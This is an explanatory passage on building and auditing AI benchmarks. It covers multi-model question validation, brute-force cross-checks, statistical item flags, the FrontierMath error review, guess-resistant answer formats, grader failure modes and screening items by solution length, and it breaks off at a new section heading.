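| Rule for accepting a question | Faulty questions accepted (of 848) | Sound questions rejected (of 1,299) |
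|---|---|---|
| One model approves | 137 | 404 |
| Two models both approve | 95 | 484 |
| Three models all approve | 75 | 500 |
| Five models all approve | 54 | 639 |

With five models, the system rejected almost half of the sound questions and still let through 54 faulty ones. Someone filtering a huge pool of synthetic problems may accept that loss. A benchmark builder whose experts spent days on each problem should reread the statement of a rejected problem rather than discard the problem.

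The two models also tended to accept the same faulty questions. Of the 848 faulty questions, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 137 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 166. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have accepted about 27 of the same questions (848 × 137/848 × 166/848), but they both accepted 95. Some of the overlap occurs because some faults are hard for anyone to notice, but whatever the cause, a second model's approval adds much less assurance than its own error rate would suggest.

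Splitting the check into stages helped only modestly. When Shen and colleagues asked o4-mini directly whether each question was valid, 78.9% of the questions it accepted were sound, compared with 80.9% when it went through the stages. The staged version also kept more of the sound questions. Removing the fifth stage, which checks for missing conditions, slightly improved the balance between accepting bad questions and rejecting good ones, which suggests that this stage raised many false alarms. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better at every stage.

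### Comparing the solution with a slow, simple program

When a program can compute the answer, a builder doesn't have to rely on anyone's judgement. For example, the set {1, ..., 20} has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and a program can check them all in seconds and count those with no two consecutive numbers. This method uses no recurrence or starting values, so it can't repeat a mistake in the author's derivation.

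Brute force can help check an item designed to resist it, because a program that can't solve the full problem can still solve small versions. Take the corrupted solution from the previous section, in which a(1) = 1 instead of 2. It gives a(2) = 2 for the set {1, 2}, but listing the subsets gives three: the empty set, {1} and {2}. This mismatch exposes the error, and would do so even if the item asked about a set of a million numbers. However, small cases test the method, not the last step. If the author had used the right recurrence but mistyped the final result as 17,710, every small case would still match.

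The brute-force program is more useful if its author hasn't seen the reference solution. AutoCode had one model write both, but *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that writes the brute-force program from the problem statement alone. The system makes programming problems harder by changing the reference solution and then writing a new statement to match. To check that the two agree, it compares outputs from three sources: the new reference solution, the brute-force program, and a model that reads only the statement and works out what the public examples should output.

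The pattern of agreement helps to locate the fault. For the subset item, it might look like this.

| Reference solution | Brute-force program | Reader of the statement | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,711 | 17,711 | 17,711 | None found |
| 10,946 | 17,711 | 17,711 | The reference solution has an error |
| 15,127 | 17,711 | 17,711 | The statement leaves out the circle |
| 17,711 | 17,710 | 17,711 | The brute-force program has a bug |
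| 15,127 | 15,127 | 17,711 | The reader made a mistake, or the statement is ambiguous |

The reference solution is outvoted in both the second and third rows, but for different reasons. Someone has to read it to find out whether the author solved the stated problem incorrectly or solved a different one. A simple majority vote would replace the key with 17,711 in both cases, which in the third row would change the problem the author meant to set. BenchEvolver tries to repair an inconsistent item a limited number of times, then rejects it if the repairs fail.

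Claude Opus 4.7 later judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid when GPT-5.4-mini ran the system and 89.9% when Gemini 3 Flash did. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the statement first instead of starting from the solution, the figure was only 79.3%. The accepted problems had all passed the three-way check, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a problem is valid, and the share of valid problems depends heavily on how they are generated. Because the judge was also a model, both it and the check may have missed some faults.

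Many scientific programming problems have no brute-force solution. For these, BenchEvolver has a model write an independent solution from the statement and runs it against the hidden tests. If the solution fails, the statement may not contain enough information to reproduce the intended calculation.

### Statistical flags from many models' results

For a benchmark that dozens of models have already taken, a builder can look for suspicious items before anyone reads a question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If that total captures everything the results reveal about the model's ability, and the answers are otherwise independent, it follows that

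P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1. Psychologists call this the Rasch model.

Under this model, a stronger solver is more likely to succeed on every item. Success on one item therefore can't be negatively correlated with success on another across solvers, and success on any item should correlate with a higher total score. A wrong key can reverse these relationships. In a multiple-choice question, strong solvers choose the true answer and are marked wrong, while weak solvers sometimes guess the option that the key wrongly marks as correct.

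Truong and colleagues used three statistics of this kind and applied one of them, an item's average correlation with all the other items, to nine benchmarks. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. On the benchmark with the highest success rate, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. In one set of multiple-choice questions, someone had cut five options to four and removed the correct one. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread a seven as a three. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier careful revision had missed.

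This method needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, partly because similar models make similar mistakes. The method is also poorly suited to a new and very hard benchmark. If the key to the subset item is 17,710 and no model gives that answer, every model scores zero on it. Without variation in the scores, no correlation can be computed, and the item looks the same as one that is merely too difficult. The method can also flag sound items when a benchmark tests several abilities, because the models that are best at one may be weak at the others.

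They also tested whether a model could do the first round of review by having OpenAI's o1 read 100 GSM8K questions. People confirmed 98% of the faults it reported. But about 93% of the faulty questions in that sample had grading problems, such as a grader that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Only about two questions had an ambiguous statement or a wrong key, so the 98% is very weak evidence of how well o1 finds those faults.

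### The FrontierMath review

An AI-assisted review of the FrontierMath benchmark found far more errors than experts had found without AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random sample had found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction.

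The true rate was probably already higher than that. According to a summary on systems-analysis.ru, one second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. Two out of 35 is close to 1 in 20, so the published rate may include only wrong answers. Adding the missing assumptions would raise the rate to 8 out of 35, or 23%, if no problem had both faults.

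In 2026, Epoch AI began a new AI-assisted review. On 11 May, it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. It released version 2 on 12 June and listed these changes in its changelog.

| Part of the benchmark | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
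|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

In its announcements, Epoch AI describes AI-assisted flagging followed by human review, but it doesn't name the models, give their instructions or report how many flags the reviewers rejected. The case is therefore strong evidence that expert review can miss many errors, but it doesn't show how precise the AI flags were. The final share is higher than the one-third reported in May, possibly because the models flagged more problems after that date or the human reviewers found some themselves.

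Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that correcting them raised all scores while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's earlier *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of version 1. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the corrections, because the models are different. But if no model could pass any of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, the highest possible score there was 57%, and a model that scored 50% had solved about 87% of the sound problems. That share is lower if GPT-5.4 Pro passed some of the faulty ones.

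Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, collects leaderboard figures showing that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%. The scores exclude two public problems, so 35.4% means 17 out of 48. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 that Epoch AI corrected, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%. The reported score is slightly higher, so some of the rise probably comes from differences between the two runs. Still, a rise of this size suggests that most of the faulty Tier 4 problems had been counting against the model.

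The ranking could stay the same because the faulty problems lowered every strong model's score, but they also made the models look closer together than they were. If two models can solve 90% and 80% of the valid problems, but 42% of all the problems are impossible to pass, they score about 52% and 46%, and a ten-point gap shrinks to six. Rankings are less reliable when models are close to full marks. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K, where about 5% of the questions were invalid. Correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place, because the best models answered nearly all the other questions correctly.

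### When a person has to decide

In mathematics, a reviewer can often settle a dispute by working the problem again or running a program. Other questions depend on a document or a convention, and agreement between models that lack it is weak evidence. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports a review of 27 questions, many of them based on contracts and other source texts. The source supported the key in ten cases. Fourteen questions were invalid or didn't have enough source material to answer, and three were borderline. One question treated a removal as mandatory when the contract only permitted it, and another depended on a redacted exhibit. The reviewers checked the source before deciding that any key was wrong. Replacing every disputed key with the models' answer would have made some correct keys wrong and given keys to questions that had no answer.

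Deferring to the problem's author can be just as misleading. In TheoPhysEval (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers initially counted as wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Trusting those solutions would have understated the model's performance and left wrong answer keys in the benchmark.

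Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, two physics PhD students independently reviewed each of 196 questions on which a model's answer had been rejected, and decided whether the fault lay with the benchmark, the grader or the model. They disagreed on 56 (29%), and a third reviewer settled those. Both students saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them in the same direction. It would be safer for reviewers to solve the item before seeing the key or the model's answer. If two competent reviewers still read the statement differently, the builder should rewrite or remove the item, because choosing a key by majority vote would leave the statement ambiguous.

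## Choosing answers that are hard to guess and grading them correctly

A solver can still guess the answer when the problem statement is clear and the answer key is correct. If the subset item asked only whether the count is odd or even, random guessing would be right half the time. Asking for the exact number makes guessing much harder, but the grader has to recognise 17711, 17,711 and 1.7711 × 10⁴ as the same answer. In general, more complicated answers are harder to guess but can be written in more ways.

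### How much guessing can add to a score

Let p be the chance that one guess is right. If the score counts an item as solved when any of k attempts succeeds, and the guesses are independent, the chance of a false pass is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each guess has a probability p = 1% of being correct, the chance that at least one of eight attempts passes is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. On a benchmark of 100 such items, a model with no relevant ability would pass about one item with a single attempt and almost eight with eight attempts. For four-option multiple choice, p is 25% and the chance of passing an item within eight attempts is 90%. Averaging the scores over the attempts avoids this problem, because the expected average is p regardless of the number of attempts.

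Guesses from one model are rarely independent. If the model repeats the same guess, extra attempts don't raise its chance of passing. If it never repeats a guess, its chance is slightly higher than the formula gives, 8% in the first example.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the benchmark's original announcement, set the best-known limit on guessing. It described the problems as "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. The answers were large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and reviewers checked that each problem was hard to guess. The 1% figure therefore rests on expert judgement, and the second review of 35 problems mentioned earlier found two that were too easy to guess.

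*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose organisers collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians and required each answer to be "unguessable". Roughly, this meant that a reader who made several guesses without working out any details should have no realistic chance of being right. The organisers admit that this was sometimes hard to achieve, because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers. In one stage of the evaluation, each model had 20 attempts at a question, and one correct attempt counted as solving it. If each attempt were an independent guess with a 1% chance of being right, a model would still solve the question 18% of the time.

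A builder can also estimate p directly by giving a model the problem statement, telling it to answer without any working, and collecting its guesses. If about 300 independent guesses all miss, the builder can be 95% confident that p is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. This is practical because short answers take little compute. However, the result applies only to the model tested, and a strong model may do some of the mathematics even when told not to.

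### Large answers that follow a pattern

The answer 17,711 can be guessed from small cases, even though a blind guess at a five-digit number has only a 1 in 90,000 chance of being right. The counts for sets of one, two, three and four numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 8. Anyone who recognises the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, can continue it to 17,711 without showing that the rule holds. The number of digits is therefore a poor guide to p when a few small cases give the answer away. In one version of their instructions to models, Ren and colleagues banned extrapolating from small cases, along with guessing the form of a formula and then fitting its constants.

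Physics answers can also be easy to guess, because elegant results often come out as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details of the system. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of research-level physics problems designed to avoid this. The problems use systems and quantities for which wrong reasoning would lead to a different answer. An answer usually includes at least one quantity without a familiar value, such as a decimal to several places or a large integer. In the published example, the answer is one minus a ratio of two polynomials with ten terms in total. This is very hard to guess, but a correct solver might well write it in a different form.

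When the natural question has a yes-or-no answer, CritPt asks several related questions and gives credit only if all the answers are right. Ten independent yes-or-no guesses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being right. Related questions give less protection, since a solver who guesses one correctly may be able to infer others.

### What the options give away in multiple choice

With four options, the chance p of guessing correctly is at least 25%, and it rises to 50% for a solver that can rule out two of them. A common test for whether the options contain cues to the answer is to hide the question and see if a model still beats chance.

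An item isn't always faulty when a model can answer it from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that, which uses some of the knowledge the item is meant to test.

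BenchMarker, their auditing tool, tries to separate these cases. Three models are given only the options, then choose an answer and guess the question. Another model compares the guessed question with the real one. The tool flags a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer and the guessed question doesn't match.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models got 83% right from the options alone, but the tool flagged only 6% as shortcuts. On SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, it flagged just over a fifth. Balepur and colleagues found that removing the flagged items from 12 benchmarks didn't change the ranking of ten models. When the models could see the questions, they averaged 73% on flagged items and 77% on the rest across the benchmarks.

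The 6% may be too low, because a model that had memorised an item during training could also reconstruct the question from its options, and the tool would classify that as harmless. This could have happened with TruthfulQA, since the same audit found 47% of its items online. The model that compared the questions matched human labels only 82% of the time, so its flags are better used to select items for review than to delete them automatically.

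Adding more options lowers p but can introduce "wrong" options that are also correct. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, using a language model to write the new ones. Balepur and colleagues found that the share of items with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about how an element's atomic number changes, the key is "zero" and "does not change" is marked wrong. Both are correct, so even a model that gets the physics right has to guess which one is the key.

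*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes pooling the existing options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one list, then asking the model to match each question with its answer. For five four-option questions, this lowers the chance of guessing every answer correctly from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 1.9 million. Wrong options are also harder to eliminate, because those written for one question are often plausible answers to the others.

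A model that recognises the right answer should lose nothing from this change, provided no other option also answers the question. On a set of questions about long passages, the strongest model lost 3 percentage points and the weakest lost 24. To test whether the longer prompt caused the drop, Eltahir and colleagues kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated groups. Every text model then matched or beat its ordinary multiple-choice score, which suggests that the models had earned most of the lost points by eliminating wrong options.

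They also removed the correct answer from some of the lists and let models reply that none was correct. Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered at least 87% of those questions. Builders should therefore expect models to guess even when the instructions let them decline.

### Types of grader and their typical errors

Harder formats need more capable graders, and each type of grader has its own typical errors.

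| Grader | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the key | The key appears somewhere in a wrong reply, if the grader searches all of it | The solver writes 0.5 and the key is 1/2 |
| Symbolic equivalence, checked by an algebra program | An expression that merely restates the problem | A correct expression that the program can't simplify |
| Numerical tolerance | A rough estimate or a near miss | Harmless rounding, if the tolerance is too narrow |
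| Test cases for a submitted function | A function that is right only on the chosen inputs | A correct function that runs out of time |
| A language model as judge | A vague or empty answer that the judge accepts | An equivalent answer that the judge doesn't recognise |

Exact matching is safest when the model submits its final answer separately. *EasyMath* (2025) discusses how a grader that searches the whole response can find the right number even when the model's conclusion is wrong. On the subset item, for example, a model might list the Fibonacci numbers 10,946, 17,711 and 28,657 and then choose the last one by mistake. A grader that looks for the correct answer, 17,711, anywhere in the text would pass this response. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has also had string-matching faults.

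Tolerances make it easier to pass by guessing, which a large exact answer is meant to prevent. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) explains that under exact matching, a model gets no credit for knowing an answer's approximate size. If it knows only that the subset count lies between 17,000 and 18,000, a random guess in that range succeeds about 0.1% of the time. With a tolerance of 5%, every guess in the range would pass. At 15%, the grader would also accept 15,127, the answer to the circular version of the problem.

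CritPt uses different grading methods for different types of answer. Physicists set a tolerance for each approximate number, while exact results have to match to 12 significant digits. An algebra program compares formulas, with extra routines for expressions that its standard methods can't simplify. If a formula has too many equivalent forms, the model submits a function instead, and the grader runs it on inputs that a physicist selected. The model solves each problem in ordinary prose before filling in a code template, so formatting rules don't interfere with its reasoning.

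FrontierMath now takes a similar approach. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, and the prompt states what type of object to return. Stating the type prevents many correct answers from being marked wrong, though it may make the answers to some problems slightly easier to guess.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

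Model judges can grade answers that no simple rule covers, but they need enough mathematical ability to compare them. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues tested this on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026).

The team first cleaned the benchmark. A mathematician went through all 4,428 problems twice, and the team edited 647 of them (14.6%), for example to fix formatting or restore missing information. They also tagged 247 (5.6%) as non-standard, mostly because the problem needed an image or asked for a proof or an estimate. A grader that compares final answers can't grade these fairly. On one proof problem, the judge marked GPT-5's proof wrong because it didn't match the short reference answer. On an estimation problem, GPT-5's answer got no credit, though it would have earned 18.44 points out of 20 under the contest's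 rules.

The cleaned version, Omni-MATH-2, has 4,181 problems after the tagged ones are removed. On these, Ballon and colleagues compared Omni-Judge, the original benchmark's judge, with GPT-5 mini. The two disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of those cases. In 14, the problem or its key was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent.

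That figure is a share of the disagreements, not of all answers. If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge misjudged about 280 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 7%. The true rate could be higher, since the audit didn't cover cases where both judges made the same mistake.

An error rate of 7% can easily change a ranking when the best models score around 85%. Here, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading. The judges differed most on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge's score was 12 percentage points lower for one model and 3.9 points higher for another, so subtracting a fixed correction from every score would not help.

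In one of the harder cases, the answer key was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The two are equal, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because they looked different. A program could have compared them for n = 1 to 100 almost instantly. A match at all 100 values wouldn't prove them equal, but it would be a good reason not to reject the answer.

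A better judge can also follow a wrong answer key more closely. One problem asked for every pair of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs and missed others, such as (9, 2), where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct, while Omni-Judge accepted the answer. Builders should let a judge report a suspected error in the key separately from its verdict.

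### A test set for the grader

A builder can extend the earlier check, which submits the key and a few wrong answers, into a fuller test set. For the subset item, the set might look like this.

| Submission | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 17711, or 17,711, or 1.7711 × 10⁴ | Accept | The parser is too strict about format |
| 89 × 199 | Accept, if the rules allow unevaluated products | The grader compares text instead of values |
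| 17,710, or 10,946, or 28,657, or 15,127 | Reject | The tolerance is too wide, or the judge is careless |
| An empty reply, or "I could not find the count" | Reject | The grader treats missing output as a match |
| "17,710 or 17,711" | Reject | A solver can earn credit by hedging |
| Working that mentions 17,711 and a final answer of 28,657 | Reject | The grader searches the whole reply |

Near misses are more useful if they come from mistakes that a solver might make. Here, 17,710 leaves out the empty set, while 10,946 and 28,657 are the counts for sets of 19 and 21 numbers. If the correct answer is a list, the test set should include a reordered version, a version with one entry missing and a version with one wrong entry added. The grader should accept only the reordered version, or reject all three if order matters.

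The builder also needs to run a model judge twice on the same answers to see whether its verdicts change, and to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. *LUDIUS* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, reports both checks. The judge reproduced every original outcome when it rescored 273 episodes, and it agreed with the majority of three people on about 90% of the sampled points, about as often as the people agreed with each other. The human comparison is more important because a judge can be consistently wrong, for example by always rejecting correct answers that are unsimplified fractions.

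Rescoring also helps to explain why a model's score changes between runs. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026), a judge scored records of AI agents' research work on ten dimensions. On one dimension, scoring the same record twice changed the score by 0.05 on average, while a second run by the same agent changed it by 0.14, so most of the variation between runs came from the agent. On another, the averages were 0.13 and 0.11, so the judge alone could account for all the variation between runs.

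### Asking again, and asking a close variant

Once the grader is reliable, repeating the question is a simple way to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. A solver that guesses independently among four options has a 0.4% chance of being right four times in a row. With five options, the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is about 1 in 10 million, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025).

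Requiring models to be right across repeated tries and variants of a question can lower scores even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success was enough.

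Some drop is inevitable under a stricter rule, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, is right four times in a row only 88.5% of the time. Also, each original prompt was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable these models are on easy tasks in general. It does show that a single-try score of 97% can hide frequent failures on questions the model is able to answer.

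Repeated attempts alone can't distinguish luck from an ability that works only some of the time. In the Leipzig evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once in 20 attempts, but 19 of them no more than three times. If p, the chance of guessing correctly, is 1%, three or more correct guesses in 20 would happen about once in 1,000 cases, so luck is a poor explanation for three successes. If a question has only ten plausible answers, p is 10% and the same result would happen 32% of the time. A benchmark builder therefore needs to estimate p for each question to interpret a few successes. A rule that every attempt must succeed would give no credit whether those successes came from luck or from an unreliable ability.

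Repeating an item also can't remove a bias or shortcut that gives the same answer every time. A model that always chooses the second option will pass every identical repeat of an item whose key is the second option. Changing the order of the options exposes this bias. Changing the numbers exposes some memorised answers. If the subset item used {1, ..., 23}, for example, a model that had memorised 17,711 would fail. But a model that had spotted the Fibonacci pattern without proving it would correctly answer 75,025, and would pass every repeat and every variant of this kind. A grader could detect the missing proof only by checking the model's written working.

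## Screening items by the length of their solutions

Builders can also look for items with shortcuts before running any model on the benchmark. The quickest way is a length screen, which flags an item for a reviewer if its solution is shorter than a set minimum or longer than a set maximum. A program can apply this screen to thousands of items in seconds, but solution length is only loosely related to whether an item has a shortcut.

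### Which length to measure

A builder can measure the author's written solution in words or pages, or a program or formal proof in lines. A builder can also count the tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model writes while attempting the item. An item can be short by one measure and long by another. The reference solution to the subset item takes about 50 words, a program that enumerates the subsets takes one line, and a model that double-checks its work could write thousands of tokens.

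Harder problems tend to have longer written solutions. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) collected 5,409 problems from US mathematics contests, most with solutions written by people. Harder levels had longer human solutions, and all ten models tested also wrote more on them. But a trend across levels is little help in judging any one problem. About half the problems had more than one human solution, and one had 14, so the measured length depends on which solution the builder has. To look for shortcuts, the builder would want the length of the shortest possible solution, which nobody normally knows.

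### Lower and upper limits

A very short solution may mean that the item is trivial, or that a known theorem gives the answer in one line. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) sets a minimum solution length for software tasks, in which a model has to change a codebase so that it passes a set of tests. The reference solution is the change that the software's developers made. *SWE-Bench Pro* excludes tasks with reference solutions of 1 to 10 lines, because 161 of the 500 tasks in an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, needed only one or two lines. The solutions that remain in *SWE-Bench Pro* average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

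The minimum length has to apply to each item, because an average can hide short solutions. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that the average solution in SWE-bench Verified changes 13.3 lines, but nearly a third of the tasks need only one or two. This screen would also exclude some hard tasks, such as a bug that takes a day to diagnose and one edited line to fix.

A long solution may mean that the item is mostly tedious calculation, that it combines several tasks, or that nobody has checked all the working. *SWE-rebench* (2025) limits the tasks used to test agents to 500 words and three files, partly to keep them manageable for the models of the time. The average SWE-Bench Pro solution changes more than three files. The two benchmarks had different aims for their tasks, so a builder can't simply copy a limit from another benchmark.

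### How many short programs there are

The case for a lower limit is strongest when a solver can search through programs. Suppose a solution is a sequence of steps, and each step is one of 50 basic operations. The numbers of possible programs with four and eight steps are

50⁴ = 6,250,000 and 50⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹³.

A computer that tests a million programs a second could test all the four-step programs in about six seconds. The eight-step programs would take it about 15 months, but 1,000 such computers would need 11 hours.

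Search programs can also skip many candidates. *Gauging Research in Program Synthesis with a Massive Open Online Contest* (Akiba, Imajo and colleagues) describes a 2013 contest in which teams had five minutes to reproduce a secret program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The organisers told them the program's size, which is roughly the number of operations and values in it. The winning team listed around 100 million candidates per round and discarded any that a simple rule could rewrite as another, such as those with a double negation. This covered every possible secret program up to size 15. The team's cloud computing for the whole contest cost less than $80.

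Many secret programs were also longer than they needed to be. The organisers had generated them at random, and the winners matched one of size 23 with a program of size 14. For a set of bonus problems, the organisers built programs from pieces that they had proved couldn't be shortened below a chosen size. Proving this meant ruling out every smaller program, which took several days of processor time on a 32-core workstation even for small pieces and would be impossible for most benchmark items.

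The winners used search to solve even a bonus problem of size 43, in about four minutes, with a program of size 51. Trying every program of that size would have taken far too long, so they found small programs that each fitted some of the examples and joined them with conditions. A long solution therefore gives little protection against search if the solver can test parts of it separately.

These counts also apply only to searches over programs. Brute force on the subset item tries subsets, whose number does not depend on the length of the solution. If the item used {1, ..., 100}, the reference solution would be just as short, but there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, far too many to enumerate.

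### Program search on the ARC puzzles

When many items have short programs as solutions, brute-force search can solve some of them, as happened with the ARC puzzles. François Chollet introduced these in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations.

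Other entries solved different puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the hidden set, mostly with variations of the same method. It concludes that nearly half of the puzzles might be solved by exhaustive search, without the abstract reasoning that the benchmark was meant to test.

ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, was designed to be "less brute-forcible". According to the changelog on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page, the builders removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved. This is better than screening by length because it uses the results of real searches. The new puzzles also need longer programs. Some combine several interacting rules, some have steps that each depend on the previous one, and in others a cue in the grid changes how the rule applies.

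The second version's puzzles were much harder for every system tested, but the scores don't show that they were especially hard for brute-force search. The 2020 winner's program fell from 17.0% on the first version to 1.6% on the second, while OpenAI's o3 model, at its medium setting, fell from 53.0% to 3.0%, a larger drop in proportion. Both second-version scores are also below 5%, a range that Chollet and colleagues treat as mostly noise.

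The minimum program length also depends on the available operations. In an interview quoted in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), Chollet argued that with the right set of operations, even crude brute-force search could solve ARC at human level. The subset item is an extreme case, because a solver with a built-in Fibonacci function needs only a single call. Any estimate like 50⁸ therefore assumes that the builder knows which operations the solver will have.

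*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* reports that AI has since overtaken people on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation suspects a different shortcut this time, training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Screening items by solution length can't detect this kind of familiarity.

For the third version of its benchmark, a set of small games, the foundation used program length to check that the games differed enough. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. To guard against brute-force search, the foundation directly measured how often random play won a level and required that it win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

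### Hard problems with short solutions

The clearest case against a lower limit on solution length is the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and proposed that every polynomial function of a certain kind has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The counterexample is 216 characters long, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

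A length screen would have flagged this problem as probably trivial, even though it had resisted mathematicians for 87 years. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Even with an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10²⁸¹ strings of 216 characters. A sensible search would skip the meaningless ones, but a short solution can still be far too hard to find by enumeration.

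First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, chose problems with fairly short proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) asked mathematicians for problems that needed a "nonstandard insight" and had a known proof of at most eight pages, up from five in the first batch. Each contributor also described what was new in the argument and estimated its difficulty, for example by how long it had taken to find. An expert referee then checked each human proof, which is much more practical when the proofs are short.

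A problem can be hard even if its proof fits within the page limit. The team tested four AI systems on ten problems and allowed up to 12 pages per answer. For seven problems, referees rated at least one answer as essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry, although its human proof also fitted within the limit.

The limit also couldn't identify problems that someone could solve by looking up a result. An author who doesn't know about a published result may write several pages to prove something that follows from it in one line, which makes the solution long enough to pass the screen. Preliminary tests with AI models did identify such problems. The team dropped one candidate because a model's answer reduced it immediately to a published result, and another because a model's search found a reference that quickly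 gave the answer.

Padding has the same effect. If the author of the subset item wrote out all 19 additions, the solution would be much longer, but the problem would be no harder. One remedy is to have a model rewrite every solution in the same concise style before measuring it. This should also reduce differences between authors, but someone needs to check that the model hasn't cut essential steps.

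### Long outputs and tedious calculation

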